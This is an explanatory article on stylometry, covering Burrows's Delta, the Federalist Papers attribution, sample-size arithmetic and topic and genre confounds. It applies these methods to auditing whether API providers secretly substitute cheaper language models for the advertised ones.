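# Authorship attribution and the fingerprinting of language models served through APIs

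## What a buyer of model access cannot see, and what a word-frequency fingerprint is

Authorship attribution is the practice of inferring who wrote a text from the text itself. It relies largely on stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, which scholars have applied to disputed essays, plays and novels for about sixty years. Buyers of access to large language models now face a form of the same problem. Companies sell this access through an API (application programming interface). A customer's software sends a prompt to an internet address, called an endpoint, and receives generated text. The customer chooses a model by name and pays that model's price. Nothing in the returned text proves that the named model wrote it, so a provider can secretly substitute a cheaper model and keep the difference in price. Several research groups have therefore built fingerprints, which are statistical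 profiles of a model's output, to check whether the text came from the named model.

### The chain from developer to buyer

A developer trains a language model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that turn a prompt into an answer. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model directly or through a cloud host. Amazon, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its Bedrock service. Other developers release the weights, as Alibaba does with many of its Qwen models, so anyone with the hardware can host them.

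OpenRouter, an aggregator, forwards each request for a named model to one of the companies hosting that model. By default it sets aside hosts with recent outages and chooses randomly among the cheap ones, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. A host charging $1 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) is therefore nine times as likely to get the request first as one charging $3. Two requests for the same model sent a minute apart may run on different companies' machines. A host that does not support one of the buyer's settings can still receive the request, but it ignores that setting.

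Relays resell access to other companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined relays that it calls shadow APIs. Shadow APIs use their own credentials to sell access to models such as GPT-5 or Gemini in regions where the developer does not sell it, and they do not document where they send requests. The study identified 17 of these services, 15 of them run by individuals whose identities were not transparent.

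The buyer receives text, a token count and a few labels. Some hosts also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave each token, which make checking much easier. But Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) surveyed eleven providers in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found that four, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock, returned none. The last server to handle the response writes the label that names the model, and a relay can put any name there.

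Asking the model who it is does not help much either. A host can place standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the buyer's text. When Cai and colleagues included the line "You are LLaMA" in the system prompt of Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models, far fewer answers revealed the true model. Models correctly answered direct questions about their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time.

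A buyer of model access cannot see the weights or the serving configuration. The serving configuration is everything around the weights that shapes the output: the system prompt, the sampling settings (such as temperature, which governs how often the model picks a less likely word), the numerical precision, the amount of reasoning before an answer, and the software. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest hosts also differ in these choices, usually without documenting them.

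### Three claims behind one name

A model's name on a price list can carry three claims, each stronger than the one before it:

1. The family claim: some model of the named family answers, a Llama model for instance.
2. The exact-model claim: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers, and not its 8B sibling or a retrained copy.
3. The configuration claim: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers at 16-bit precision, at the buyer's temperature and with no added system prompt.

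Ordinary text is good evidence for the family claim. Cai and colleagues cite earlier classifiers that told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80%. They tried the same approach on quantized copies, in which a host has rounded the weights to fewer bits to save memory. For each of four models, they trained classifiers on 10,000 texts per version to distinguish the original from its 8-bit copies. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, where random guessing would give 50%.

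That result applies to single texts, and pooling many answers reveals finer differences. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) asked endpoints for random digits and strings, a task on which each model has its own biases. Their test, IRIS, found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same model. They attributed these to quantization and to kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on the chip. Text can therefore show that two deployments differ, but it is much harder to tell whether they differ in configuration or in weights.

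Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, measured both kinds of difference on coding agents running Qwen3.5-27B. They defined nine honest configurations, which included reasoning on or off, various system prompts, and 8-bit precision. Three of these moved the agent's behaviour a median of 4.6 to 13.5 standardized units away from the default. Three altered copies of the weights, including a 4-bit version and one with its refusals removed, moved it only 1.7 to 3.1 units. Distance from the default is therefore a poor guide to whether the model has been altered, since a tolerance wide enough to pass every honest configuration caught none of the three altered copies.

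### What can lie behind a mismatch

Substitution means that a different model answers under the claimed name. It may answer every request or only some. If $P$ is the distribution of the claimed model's answers, $R$ that of the substitute's, and $\epsilon$ the share of requests that the provider diverts, the buyer receives text from

$$Q_\epsilon = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon R.$$

A small $\epsilon$ saves less money and is much harder to detect, because most answers are genuine. Substitution probably does happen, since 11 of the 24 endpoints in the shadow-API study failed a fingerprint check.

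Substitution is harder to define when a host serves a model at lower precision. OpenRouter lets buyers filter hosts by precision, from 4-bit integers to 32-bit floating point, with a further category for "unknown", but a buyer who sets no filter can be sent to any of them. Auditors disagree on whether a lower-precision copy is still the advertised model. Cai and colleagues count an 8-bit copy as a substitute. *API-TAIL* accepts 8-bit hosts as honest and puts 4-bit ones in a separate group, while Lu and colleagues authorize 8-bit versions of Qwen3.5-27B and try to detect the developer's own 4-bit release. The same endpoint can therefore pass one audit and fail another without an error in either, so the claim being tested has to specify the precision.

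What a model name refers to can change without notice. The developer may swap in newer weights, or a host may alter its system prompt or software, and either change makes old reference samples outdated. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues caution that passing a check in one period does not establish that an endpoint will stay consistent in the next. Developers have also changed answers without saying so. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic apologized for hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5 that altered its answers to suspected distillation requests, which are attempts to train another model on its output. The company replaced the safeguards with a visible switch to Claude Opus 4.8.

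Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* describes disclosed routing, in which the customer can see that the model has switched. A customer who requests Claude Fable 5 can add a setting that lets a fallback Claude model answer within the same call if a safety classifier declines the prompt. The response's model field then reads, for example, "claude-opus-4-8" instead of "claude-fable-5", and a separate block marks the handoff. For about an hour afterwards, later turns of that conversation can go straight to the fallback model. These turns carry no handoff block, but the model field still names the model that answered. An auditor who compared only the text with a Fable reference would find a real mismatch, though no one had been deceived. If a relay removed the model field before passing the response to the buyer, the switch would be undisclosed.

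### Burrows's Delta

A word-frequency fingerprint is the set of rates at which a source uses common words. Stylometrists favour function words, which are grammatical words such as "the", "of" or "upon" that carry little subject matter. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026) gives two statistical reasons for this, which are that function words occur often enough for their rates to be estimated reliably and that they appear in nearly every document. Their rates do shift with subject and genre, although many people have considered them independent of topic.

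The relative frequency of a word is its count divided by the length of the text. Thirteen uses of "the" in 200 words make 65 per 1,000. Simply adding up the differences between two texts' rates would let "the" drown out "upon", because "the" is many times more common and its rate swings more in absolute terms. The z-score corrects for this. For a word with rate $p$ in one text, and with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across a collection of texts,

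$$z = \frac{p-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

A z-score of 2 means that the text uses the word two standard deviations more often than the average text does. John Burrows proposed Delta in 2002 as the mean absolute difference between two texts' z-scores. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, define it in the same way. If $z_k(S)$ is the z-score of the $k$-th word in text $S$, then for two texts $S$ and $T$ and a list of $n$ words,

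$$\Delta(S,T) = \frac{|z_1(S)-z_1(T)| + |z_2(S)-z_2(T)| + \dots + |z_n(S)-z_n(T)|}{n}.$$

Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, leave out the division by $n$, which does not change any ranking as long as the word list stays the same. They quote Burrows's reason for standardizing, which was to treat all the words "as markers of potentially equal power". In their collection of English novels, words below about the hundredth rank contributed almost nothing without standardization.

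Suppose an endpoint's answers might come from model A or model B. The numbers below are invented, and the rates are per 1,000 words.

| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Endpoint: rate (z) | Model A: rate (z) | Model B: rate (z) | Gap in z to A | Gap in z to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 65 (0.5) | 56 (−0.4) | 64 (0.4) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| of | 30 | 5 | 32 (0.4) | 30 (0.0) | 31 (0.2) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
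| upon | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 (−1.0) | 0.6 (−0.8) | 2.0 (2.0) | 0.2 | 3.0 |

Delta to model A is (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.5, and Delta to model B is (0.1 + 0.2 + 3.0) / 3 = 1.1, so the method picks A. Comparing raw rates would favor B instead, because the differences total 11.1 per 1,000 words for A and only 3.5 for B.

This comparison depends on the single word "upon", which is risky. At 0.5 uses per 1,000 words, "upon" would appear in roughly one 200-word answer out of ten, so estimating its rate takes a lot of text. A host could also raise the rate without changing the weights, by adding a system prompt that asks for formal English. Practitioners therefore compare the frequencies of hundreds or thousands of different words. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, found that the author's signal lies in the pattern of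 deviations from average use across the most frequent words, more than in the size of the deviations or in a few particular words.

Delta also works on text that models write. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025) grouped Russian diary entries written by people and by several models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Delta on single words scored about 0.53, and a variant that counts three-word sequences and compares profiles by the angle between them scored about 0.70. On a second Russian collection, related model families clustered together. This is encouraging for identifying a model's family but less so for identifying the exact model, because close relatives are the most likely substitutes and the hardest to tell apart.

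### Questions an audit can ask, and how it can go wrong

A Delta of 0.5 makes model A the closer match of the two models, but it does not establish that model A wrote the answers, because a model C that nobody sampled might have scored 0.2. What a score can establish depends on the question being asked, and how far to trust it depends on the test's error rates. The figures in this table are again invented.

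| Term | Meaning | Example at an API |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Choosing the source of a text from a list of candidates | Which of five Qwen models wrote these 200 answers? |
| Verification | Deciding whether one named source produced a text | Did Claude Opus 5.5 write these answers, as the endpoint's name implies? |
| Closed candidate set | A list that certainly contains the true source | The host owns copies of only two models, and one of them must be answering. |
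| Open candidate set | A list that may lack the true source, so that "none of these" is a possible answer | The relay may be running a model that the auditor never sampled. |
| False-positive rate | The share of honest endpoints that a test wrongly flags | The test flags 3 of 60 honest hosts: 5%. |
| Power | The share of real substitutions that a test detects | The test catches 45 of 50 swapped endpoints: 90%. |
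| Equal error rate | The error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common | At one cut-off the test accepts 8% of swapped endpoints and rejects 8% of honest ones: 8%. |

A buyer usually faces verification with an open set. There is one name to check, and the alternatives could be anything.

A test's error rates depend on the endpoints it was tried on. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. In its trial, the test detected all 155 substitutions and wrongly flagged none of the 16 honest controls. With only 16 controls, however, a test that wrongly flags 17% of honest endpoints would still flag none about one time in twenty. When Lu and colleagues ran the KBF test on an honest Qwen3.5-27B service with its thinking preset on, a configuration the reference sample did not cover, the test wrongly flagged the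 service in 67.5% of audits.

Allowing for more configurations makes a test less likely to flag honest hosts but reduces its power to detect substitution. *API-TAIL* sets its threshold across 16 to 19 configurations of the claimed model, and on 26 honest endpoints it never wrongly flagged more than 6.9% of simulated audits. When a tenth of 200 requests were diverted to the main substitute, its power ranged from 33% to 100%, depending on the claimed model and the type of request. Its power fell to zero for one deployment of the previous Qwen release. Two older tests, adapted to the same range of configurations, caught none of the main substitutes when a tenth of requests were diverted.

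Wang condenses what stylometry's error rates depend on into four premises: one person wrote each text; there is enough writing of both known and questioned authorship; the two samples roughly match in topic, genre and date; and nobody else has edited the words. Each premise has a counterpart that an auditor can check: whether one model answers every request, how many answers the test needs, whether the reference and the suspect endpoint answered the same prompts in the same period, and whether a host has put its own instructions or filters around the model. Which of these conditions made fingerprints reliable for human authors, and does an API audit meet them?

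## How much text a fingerprint needs, from the Federalist Papers to resampling tests

Stylometry's best-known result concerns twelve essays of 1,100 to 3,000 words each. They belong to the *Federalist*, 77 newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians generally agree that Jay wrote five of the 77, Hamilton 43 and Madison 14, and that Hamilton and Madison both contributed to three. Hamilton and Madison each had a claim to the other twelve. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) used word counts to decide which of the two wrote them.

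### Hamilton or Madison

Hamilton and Madison wrote very similar prose. In 1941 Mosteller and Frederick Williams had counted sentence lengths in the undisputed essays and found averages of 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. How often each man used certain words distinguished them better. Hamilton used "upon" about 3 times per 1,000 words, and Madison about once per 6,000. A 2,000-word essay should therefore contain about six uses if Hamilton wrote it, and most likely none if Madison did.

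Madison's 14 essays were too few to estimate his habits, so Mosteller and Wallace added other political writing by him and Hamilton, including a 40,000-word Madison paper on neutral trade that they cut into 20 pieces. They ended up with 48 Hamilton papers and 50 Madison papers, or about 94,000 and 114,000 words. They called these "seemingly vast amounts, yet surprisingly little for most purposes". A word that Hamilton used 0.25 times per 1,000 words would appear about 23 times in 94,000 words, so the standard error of the estimated rate would be about a fifth of the rate.

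Mosteller and Wallace excluded words tied to subject matter, including "war", "law", "executive" and most concrete nouns and verbs. "War" did not occur in 23 of the Hamilton papers and 15 of the Madison papers, yet in three others it passed 14 uses per 1,000 words. An essay about armies is likely to use the word more than an essay about voting, whoever wrote it. The exclusions left 165 candidate words, mainly function words and abstract adverbs, and 30 of these were used in the final analysis.

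To turn counts into evidence, they needed the probability of each count under each author. The simplest model is the Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that occur independently at a steady rate. In their simplified example, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per 1,000 words and Madison 0.5 times, and a disputed essay of 2,000 words contains it four times. The probability of that count is 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the essay and 0.0153 if Madison did. The count is therefore about 10 times as probable if Madison is the author, a figure called the likelihood ratio. A reader who had thought the two equally likely should now favor Madison by about 10 to 1, and a reader who had favored Hamilton by 999 to 1 should now favor him by about 100 to 1.

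In general, if a word occurs $x$ times in an essay of $w$ thousand words, and the authors' rates per thousand are $\mu_H$ and $\mu_M$, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for Hamilton is

$$x\log\frac{\mu_H}{\mu_M} - w(\mu_H-\mu_M).$$

If the words occur independently of one another, the analyst can add these logarithms across all 30 words.

Mosteller and Wallace made two corrections that made the odds more cautious. One was to move the two authors' rates for each word closer together, because they had picked many of the words for rates that looked far apart, and part of any such gap is luck. For example, the known papers gave 0.28 and 0.70 uses of "also" per 1,000 words, and the analysis used 0.31 and 0.67.

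The other correction dealt with uneven word use. When they divided *Federalist* essays into 247 blocks of about 200 words, the Poisson model fitted Hamilton's "an", "any" and "upon" well, but it fitted "may" and "his" badly because those words bunch together in some passages. They therefore repeated the whole analysis with the negative binomial distribution, which can describe a writer whose rate changes from one piece to the next. In Madison's No. 39, "according" occurred unusually often, and this one word gave odds for Madison of about 13,600 to 1 on the Poisson model but 12 to 1 on the negative binomial.

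Their negative binomial model attributed all 98 papers of known authorship to the correct author, but this was an easy test because the word rates came from the same papers. They also ran a simpler analysis with a stricter test. They chose and weighted 20 words using about half of the known papers, then scored the other half. The gap between the two authors' average scores shrank from 6.9 standard deviations in the first half to 4.5 in the second, but the two authors' scores in the second half still did not overlap.

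The main analysis attributed all twelve disputed essays to Madison. Before some later adjustments, the lowest odds on the negative binomial model were about 245 to 1 for No. 55 and about 3,600 to 1 for No. 56. The other ten each had odds of at least 200,000 to 1. The attribution of No. 55 is less secure than its odds suggest. The simpler analysis was inconclusive for that essay, with a 90% confidence interval that ran from 18 to 1 for Madison to 1,100 to 1 for Hamilton. In a mailing-list reply to Evans (2018), *Question on sample size*, the stylometrist David Hoover wrote that his own tests almost always attributed No. 55 to Hamilton.

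### What made the case favorable

Historians had already narrowed the field to Hamilton and Madison, so Mosteller and Wallace could treat them as a closed candidate set. A third writer may have affected the odds for No. 20, one of the three shared essays. The odds for Madison were weak, and his notes suggest that he borrowed much of the text from Sir William Temple or another writer. Mosteller and Wallace wondered whether the low odds came from Hamilton's words or Temple's.

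The known and disputed essays also belonged to one genre, addressed the same readers in the same two years, and argued for the same constitution. This made a difference in word rates more likely to come from the author than a difference between a novel and a legal brief would be. The match was weaker for Madison, because 20 of his 50 papers were pieces of a single work on trade. In *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers*, Joseph Rudman (2005) questioned the choice of outside texts and the lopsided supply of known essays, and argued that later studies had inherited these problems.

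The two men also left far more writing of known authorship than is available in most disputes. Eight very common words ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also") together gave stronger evidence than "upon" did, although the two men differed much less in how often they used each one. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, credits Mosteller and Wallace with two practices that most later researchers kept: relying on frequent words, and combining many words that are each weak evidence.

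### Words needed to separate two rates

A short calculation shows why "upon" was so valuable and why one ordinary word is nearly useless. Suppose an analyst has $n$ words from each of two sources, which use a certain word at true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. If each position in the text is an independent draw, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

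A one-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap is more than $z_a = 1.645$ standard errors. For the test to succeed 90% of the time, the true gap has to exceed that threshold by another $z_b = 1.282$ standard errors. Setting $p_1 - p_2$ equal to $z_a + z_b$ standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{(z_a+z_b)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For rates of 3 and 0.2 per 1,000 words, close to those for "upon", $n$ is about 3,500 words from each source. This figure is rough because the calculation assumes a bell curve, which fits poorly when the second source would use the word only 0.7 times on average in 3,500 words. For rates of 2 and 1.5 per 1,000, $n$ is about 120,000 words, longer than many novels. The formula squares the gap between the rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the text needed.

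Even a huge reference sample doesn't remove the need for a long questioned text. If the analyst knows one source's rate exactly, that source's term drops out of the brackets, but separating rates of 2 and 1.5 per 1,000 words still takes between 50,000 and 70,000 words of the questioned text, depending on which rate is known.

### Pooling words, and allowing for clusters

Counting many words brings the requirement down. If the words are independent and the analyst weights them well, each one adds its own squared gap, measured against its own variance:

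$$n = \frac{(z_a+z_b)^2}{\sum_i \dfrac{(p_{1i}-p_{2i})^2}{p_{1i}(1-p_{1i})+p_{2i}(1-p_{2i})}}.$$

If the two sources' rates for each word differ as little as 2 and 1.5 per 1,000, a test using thirty such words would need about 4,000 words of text from each source, and a test using a hundred would need about 1,200. In practice the reduction in text is smaller, because a writer who uses "I" a lot will also use "my" a lot, so the second word partly repeats the evidence of the first. Mosteller and Wallace measured how far their 30 words departed from independence and corrected for it, and Nerbonne calls them an honorable exception among users of this kind of analysis.

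Clustering pushes the requirement back up. On the Poisson model, the variance of a word's count equals its mean $\lambda$. On the negative binomial it is $\lambda(1+\lambda/\kappa)$, where a small $\kappa$ means that the writer uses the word unevenly. The ratio of the two variances,

$$D = 1+\frac{\lambda}{\kappa},$$

is a design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the text needed. Mosteller and Wallace estimated $\kappa$ for several of Hamilton's words from the 200-word blocks. The table applies their estimates to a word that occurs 0.6 times per block on average, roughly Hamilton's rate for "upon", and shows what happens to a requirement of 3,500 words.

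| Word whose unevenness is used | $\kappa$ | Design effect | 3,500 words become |
|---|---|---|---|
| an | 6.41 | 1.09 | 3,800 |
| upon | 4.20 | 1.14 | 4,000 |
| may | 1.64 | 1.37 | 4,800 |
| his | 0.154 | 4.90 | 17,100 |

A word used as unevenly as "his" therefore needs almost five times as much text. Pronoun use depends heavily on the subject, so "his" appears far more often in an essay about a president than in one about taxes.

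These figures assume that the writer's rate changes from block to block, so a longer text averages the changes out. If one rate instead governs a whole text, length has a limit. For a text of $w$ thousand words by an author whose average rate is $\mu$ per thousand, the variance of the observed rate is

$$\frac{\mu}{w}+\frac{\mu^2}{\kappa}.$$

Lengthening the text shrinks the first term but not the second. Past a certain point, ten more pages of the same essay add almost no information about the author's style, so a second essay by the same author is much more useful. An auditor of an endpoint can request new texts at will, which someone studying Madison cannot do.

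### Eder's resampled novels

Maciej Eder tested how much text a complete attribution method needs by using samples of different lengths from texts of known authorship. *Does Size Matter?* (Eder 2010) reported the first results, and a journal article followed in 2015. He drew 500 single words at random from each text in a collection, joined them into a sample, and used Burrows's Delta, the average gap in standardized word rates, to guess the author. He then repeated this with 600 words, 700, and so on up to 20,000. Drawing every sample from the same texts kept the effects of length separate from those of genre, which comparing novels with short stories would have mixed up.

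For 63 English novels, accuracy rose steeply with sample length and leveled off at about 5,000 words. According to Eder's research group, the Computational Stylistics Group, more than 60% of attributions were false at 1,000 words. According to Wang's summary of the 2015 article, the minimum was about 5,000 words for English, German, Polish and Hungarian novels and about 2,500 for Latin prose. The 2010 report also found that 3,500 words were enough for good results on English and Latin poetry.

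Randomly drawn words are an easier test than most real cases, in which the analyst has a continuous passage. When Eder repeated the experiment with passages, attribution was less accurate in every collection, and the scores varied more. This is expected because neighboring words share a scene, a speaker and a subject, so particular words cluster. Dialogue in novels may explain part of the difference, but the effect was just as strong in poetry and in Latin non-fiction. An analyst with one continuous passage should therefore treat 5,000 words as a low estimate.

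He also built 8,192-word samples from chunks of different sizes, ranging from 4,096 pairs of words to two passages of 4,096 words. Samples made of long chunks did only slightly worse than those made of short ones, so an analyst can reasonably join short pieces into one sample. But Eder warned that real epigrams and sonnets differ from fragments of long works because their authors compress the language.

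Two years after the journal article, Eder revised his minimum in *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* (2017). The earlier studies had averaged over a whole collection, which hides differences between texts. This time he took 100 English novels by 33 authors and 100 Polish novels, and removed one novel at a time. At each sample length, he drew 100 random samples from the removed novel and counted how many the classifier attributed to the right author. He tested Delta, several of its variants and two machine-learning classifiers, with lists of 100 to 1,000 frequent words.

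Many novels could be attributed correctly with far fewer than 5,000 words. Fewer than 2,000 were enough for Henry James's *The Ambassadors* and for novels by Thackeray, Trollope and others. George Eliot's *Felix Holt* required longer samples when the word list was shorter. The scores for Galsworthy's *Saint's Progress* never stabilized, even with very long samples, and no sample length was enough to attribute Stevenson's *Catriona* correctly. The Computational Stylistics Group describes the 2015 finding as "(partially) falsified", because 1,500 words are sometimes enough and 20,000 are sometimes too few.

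An analyst with an anonymous text does not know whether it behaves like *The Ambassadors* or like *Catriona*. Eder therefore suggested checking whether repeated samples from the text keep pointing to the same author. If $p_i$ is the share of samples assigned to author $i$, the consistency index is

$$\sum_i p_i^2.$$

The index equals 1 when every sample goes to one author and 0.25 when the samples split evenly among four. For *Catriona* it was low enough to show that the wrong answer was unstable. A text whose samples all went to the same wrong author would score 1, so the index would not reveal the error.

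### Chat lines and social media posts

Most messages are much shorter than Eder's samples. Halvani, Winter and Graner (2019), in *Assessing the Applicability of Authorship Verification Methods*, tested verification on chat logs in which the questioned texts averaged about 9,600 characters. They scored each method on accuracy, with some credit for declining to answer. They then retested the six methods that scored above 0.9, cutting each questioned text to 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 250 characters (about 50 words). They did not change the known texts or the methods' decision thresholds.

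At 250 characters, the GLAD method fell from 0.970 to 0.727. Another method, COAV, fell from 0.923 to 0.505, no better than chance, because it classified 653 of 660 cases as "same author". Two other methods classified more than 90% of cases as "different author". Yet COAV still ranked likely matches above unlikely ones about as well as GLAD. Its main problem was the threshold, which Halvani and colleagues had set on long texts and which did not suit short ones. A verification test therefore needs a threshold set on samples as long as those it will be used on, or it may wrongly accept or reject nearly everyone.

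Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *GerAV*, used more than 400,000 pairs of German texts from Reddit and Twitter to measure how text length affects a method's ability to tell whether two texts share an author. They scored methods by F1, which combines the share of "same author" answers that are correct with the share of same-author pairs that the method finds. For existing methods, F1 rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1 at 900. Half of the pairs share an author, so the score at 25 words is only about 0.11 higher than the 0.67 a program would get by always answering "same author".

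Many of the long samples also join a user's separate posts, so they cover more occasions and subjects than a single post does. The rise in F1 therefore reflects both more words and more separate texts, whereas the truncated chat logs isolate the effect of length. The language models that Kiefer and colleagues trained for the task improved with length only if their training data included long samples.

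The near-perfect score at 900 words in the German test is compatible with Eder's 60% of false attributions at 1,000 words. Methods in the German test only had to answer a yes-or-no question, and some had been trained on tens of thousands of labeled pairs. In Eder's test, the method had to pick one novelist from many using the rates of 200 common words.

### More candidates, and why no single minimum exists

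Accuracy falls as the list of candidates grows. The table shows four comparisons Wang collected and the accuracy of random guessing for the longer list.

| Method | Accuracy with few candidates | Accuracy with many | Random guessing with many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-character sequences | about 80% with 2 | about 11% with 145 | 0.7% |
| Common words, newspaper columnists | 90% with 2 | 45% with 40 | 2.5% |
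| Word and character frequencies, including blogs | nearly 100% with 2 | 46% with 10,000 | 0.01% |
| A neural network trained on authorship | 91% with 10 | 72% with 250 | 0.4% |

The methods still do far better than chance, but a 45% success rate is a poor basis for an accusation. Rybicki (2015) likewise found that in a large collection of Polish literature, adding authors made attribution harder, while adding texts by the same number of authors made no difference.

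The number of rivals explains only part of the loss. To keep the chance of any false match at 5% across 39 rivals, an analyst needs a threshold of about 0.13% for each comparison. This raises $z_a$ from 1.645 to about 3.02 and multiplies the text needed by 2.2. For 9,999 rivals the factor is 3.8, so 10,000 candidates would need less than four times the text that two need if every new rival were as easy to rule out as the first. But a larger pool is also more likely to include someone who writes very much like the true author, and halving the gap in word rates by itself quadruples the text needed.

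The minimum length therefore depends on the writers being compared. Eder notes that telling Hemingway from Dickens will always be easier than telling the Brontë sisters apart. The minimum also depends on which words the analyst counts, how unevenly the author uses them, how many separate texts the sample draws on, and what error rate the analyst will accept. Practitioners still recommend round numbers to one another. Evans had been advised that 3,000 words was the threshold, and Hoover answered that the figure "isn't magic". Hoover had obtained good results with 500 words and even fewer, although results usually get worse as samples shrink, and the necessary size differs between languages.

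Some errors remain however long the text is. Eder tested Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* against a collection from which he had removed Wilde's other work. According to the Computational Stylistics Group, ordinary Delta ranked Thomas Hardy first, even with a whole novel to analyze. When Eder repeated the test 1,000 times with different numbers of frequent words, the probability split among John Galsworthy (54.2%), Hardy (34.8%) and Charlotte Brontë (11%), which was at least a sign that the true author might be missing.

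More text also makes differences in subject matter easier to detect. With enough text, the frequency of "war" would distinguish two essays by Hamilton as reliably as the frequency of "upon" distinguishes Hamilton from Madison, because the formula for $n$ applies to any gap between $p_1$ and $p_2$, whatever its cause.

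## Experiments that separate author from topic and genre

Topic confounding means mistakenly attributing to the author a difference caused by subject matter, and genre can cause the same error. To detect it, researchers need collections in which each author writes on several subjects, or tests in which the authors swap subjects. Testing a method on more texts by the same authors does not expose the error if each author keeps to the same subjects.

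### Two journalists on two subjects

In *Investigating topic influence in authorship attribution*, Mikros and Argiri (2007) collected 200 Greek newspaper articles by Pantelis Boukalas and Dimitris Maronitis. Each had written 50 on culture and 50 on politics, all for similar essay pages. The study measured 68 features that stylometrists commonly treated as independent of topic, including function-word rates, letter frequencies, word and sentence lengths, and vocabulary variety.

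Mikros and Argiri trained a classifier on these features, none of which was a content word, and it identified the correct author for 96% of the articles. When they trained it to identify the topic instead, it was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then ran a two-way analysis of variance on each feature, which separates the effects of the author, the topic, and the combination of the two. Four of the ten most frequent function words, roughly "to", "will", "don't" and "that", varied significantly with topic as well as with author. Only "kai" ("and") varied with the author alone, and the other five varied with neither. Function words hold sentences together, so a topic that calls for a different kind of sentence can change how often these words appear.

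Boukalas wrote longer sentences than Maronitis about culture but shorter ones about politics. Average sentence length was the same for both topics, so this reversal did not show in the averages. An analyst whose known samples were all about culture would associate long sentences with Boukalas and then draw the wrong conclusion from an article on politics.

Twenty-two features varied with the author and not with the topic. With only these features, the accuracy of topic classification fell to 49%, no better than chance, while the accuracy of author classification fell only to 93%. Most of the information about the author therefore did not depend on the subject. The result is somewhat optimistic, because Mikros and Argiri chose the 22 features using the same articles they tested on. Some apparent effects of topic may also have been effects of article length. Boukalas's culture articles averaged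 about 820 words and his politics articles about 430, and the share of words that occur only once falls as a text gets longer.

### Changing the genre

In *Person Identification from Text and Speech Genre Samples* (Goldstein-Stewart, Winder and Sabin, 2009), 21 students each discussed six topics, such as the Iraq war and the legalization of marijuana, in six genres: email, essay, blog, chat, interview and group discussion. Each student contributed about 22,000 words, including transcribed speech. The classifier used the rates of 659 common words and 88 word categories, such as negations and emotion words.

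The classifier identified 94% of the students when trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, but only 82% when trained on five genres and tested on the sixth. Guessing would identify about 5%. Each test document held a sixth of a student's writing, about 3,700 words on average in both tests, so text length does not explain the lower accuracy across genres.

The 82% accuracy depends on training with five other genres. When Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues trained on a single genre, with a shorter list of common words, accuracy averaged 36% from one written genre to another and 17% from one spoken genre to the other. It was 9% from speech to writing and 6% from writing to speech, which is close to guessing. Part of this drop comes from less training text, but even a classifier trained on all four written genres identified only 23% of the students in discussions and 29% in interviews.

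In a further test, the researchers added the rates of five topic words ("catholic", "church", "marijuana", "marriage" and "school") to one set of features. With marijuana as the unseen topic, accuracy fell from 95% to 29%, and removing only "marijuana" brought it back to 90%. Few of the training texts contained that word, so the classifier associated it with the few students who had used it, and then assigned many of the marijuana texts to the same person. When genre was the unseen condition, the five words did not reduce accuracy (75% without them, 76% with them), because every topic appeared in both the training and the test texts.

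### Making the topic point to the wrong author

A classifier can have access to topic information without relying on it much. In *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis*, Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues (2020) measured this reliance directly using fan fiction, which fans write with the characters and settings of an existing work, such as the Harry Potter books. They call that work the fandom, and it mixes topic and genre.

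For each trial, Bischoff and colleagues used two authors who had both written in the same two fandoms. They trained a classifier on 100,000 words by one author in one fandom and 100,000 words by the other author in the other fandom, cut into 500-word chunks. They then tested it on new chunks with the same pairing of author and fandom, and on chunks with the pairing swapped. The features were the frequencies of three-character sequences, which pick up grammatical endings and common words but also pieces of names.

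The table gives the average accuracy over at least ten trials, and guessing would score 50%. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which both authors' training texts covered two fandoms and the test texts covered a third.

| Method | Same pairing | Swapped pairing | New fandom after training on two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 100% | 44.6% | 91.7% |
| Random forest | 97.4% | 50.6% | 87.5% |
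| Support vector machine | 98.9% | 67.4% | 92.6% |
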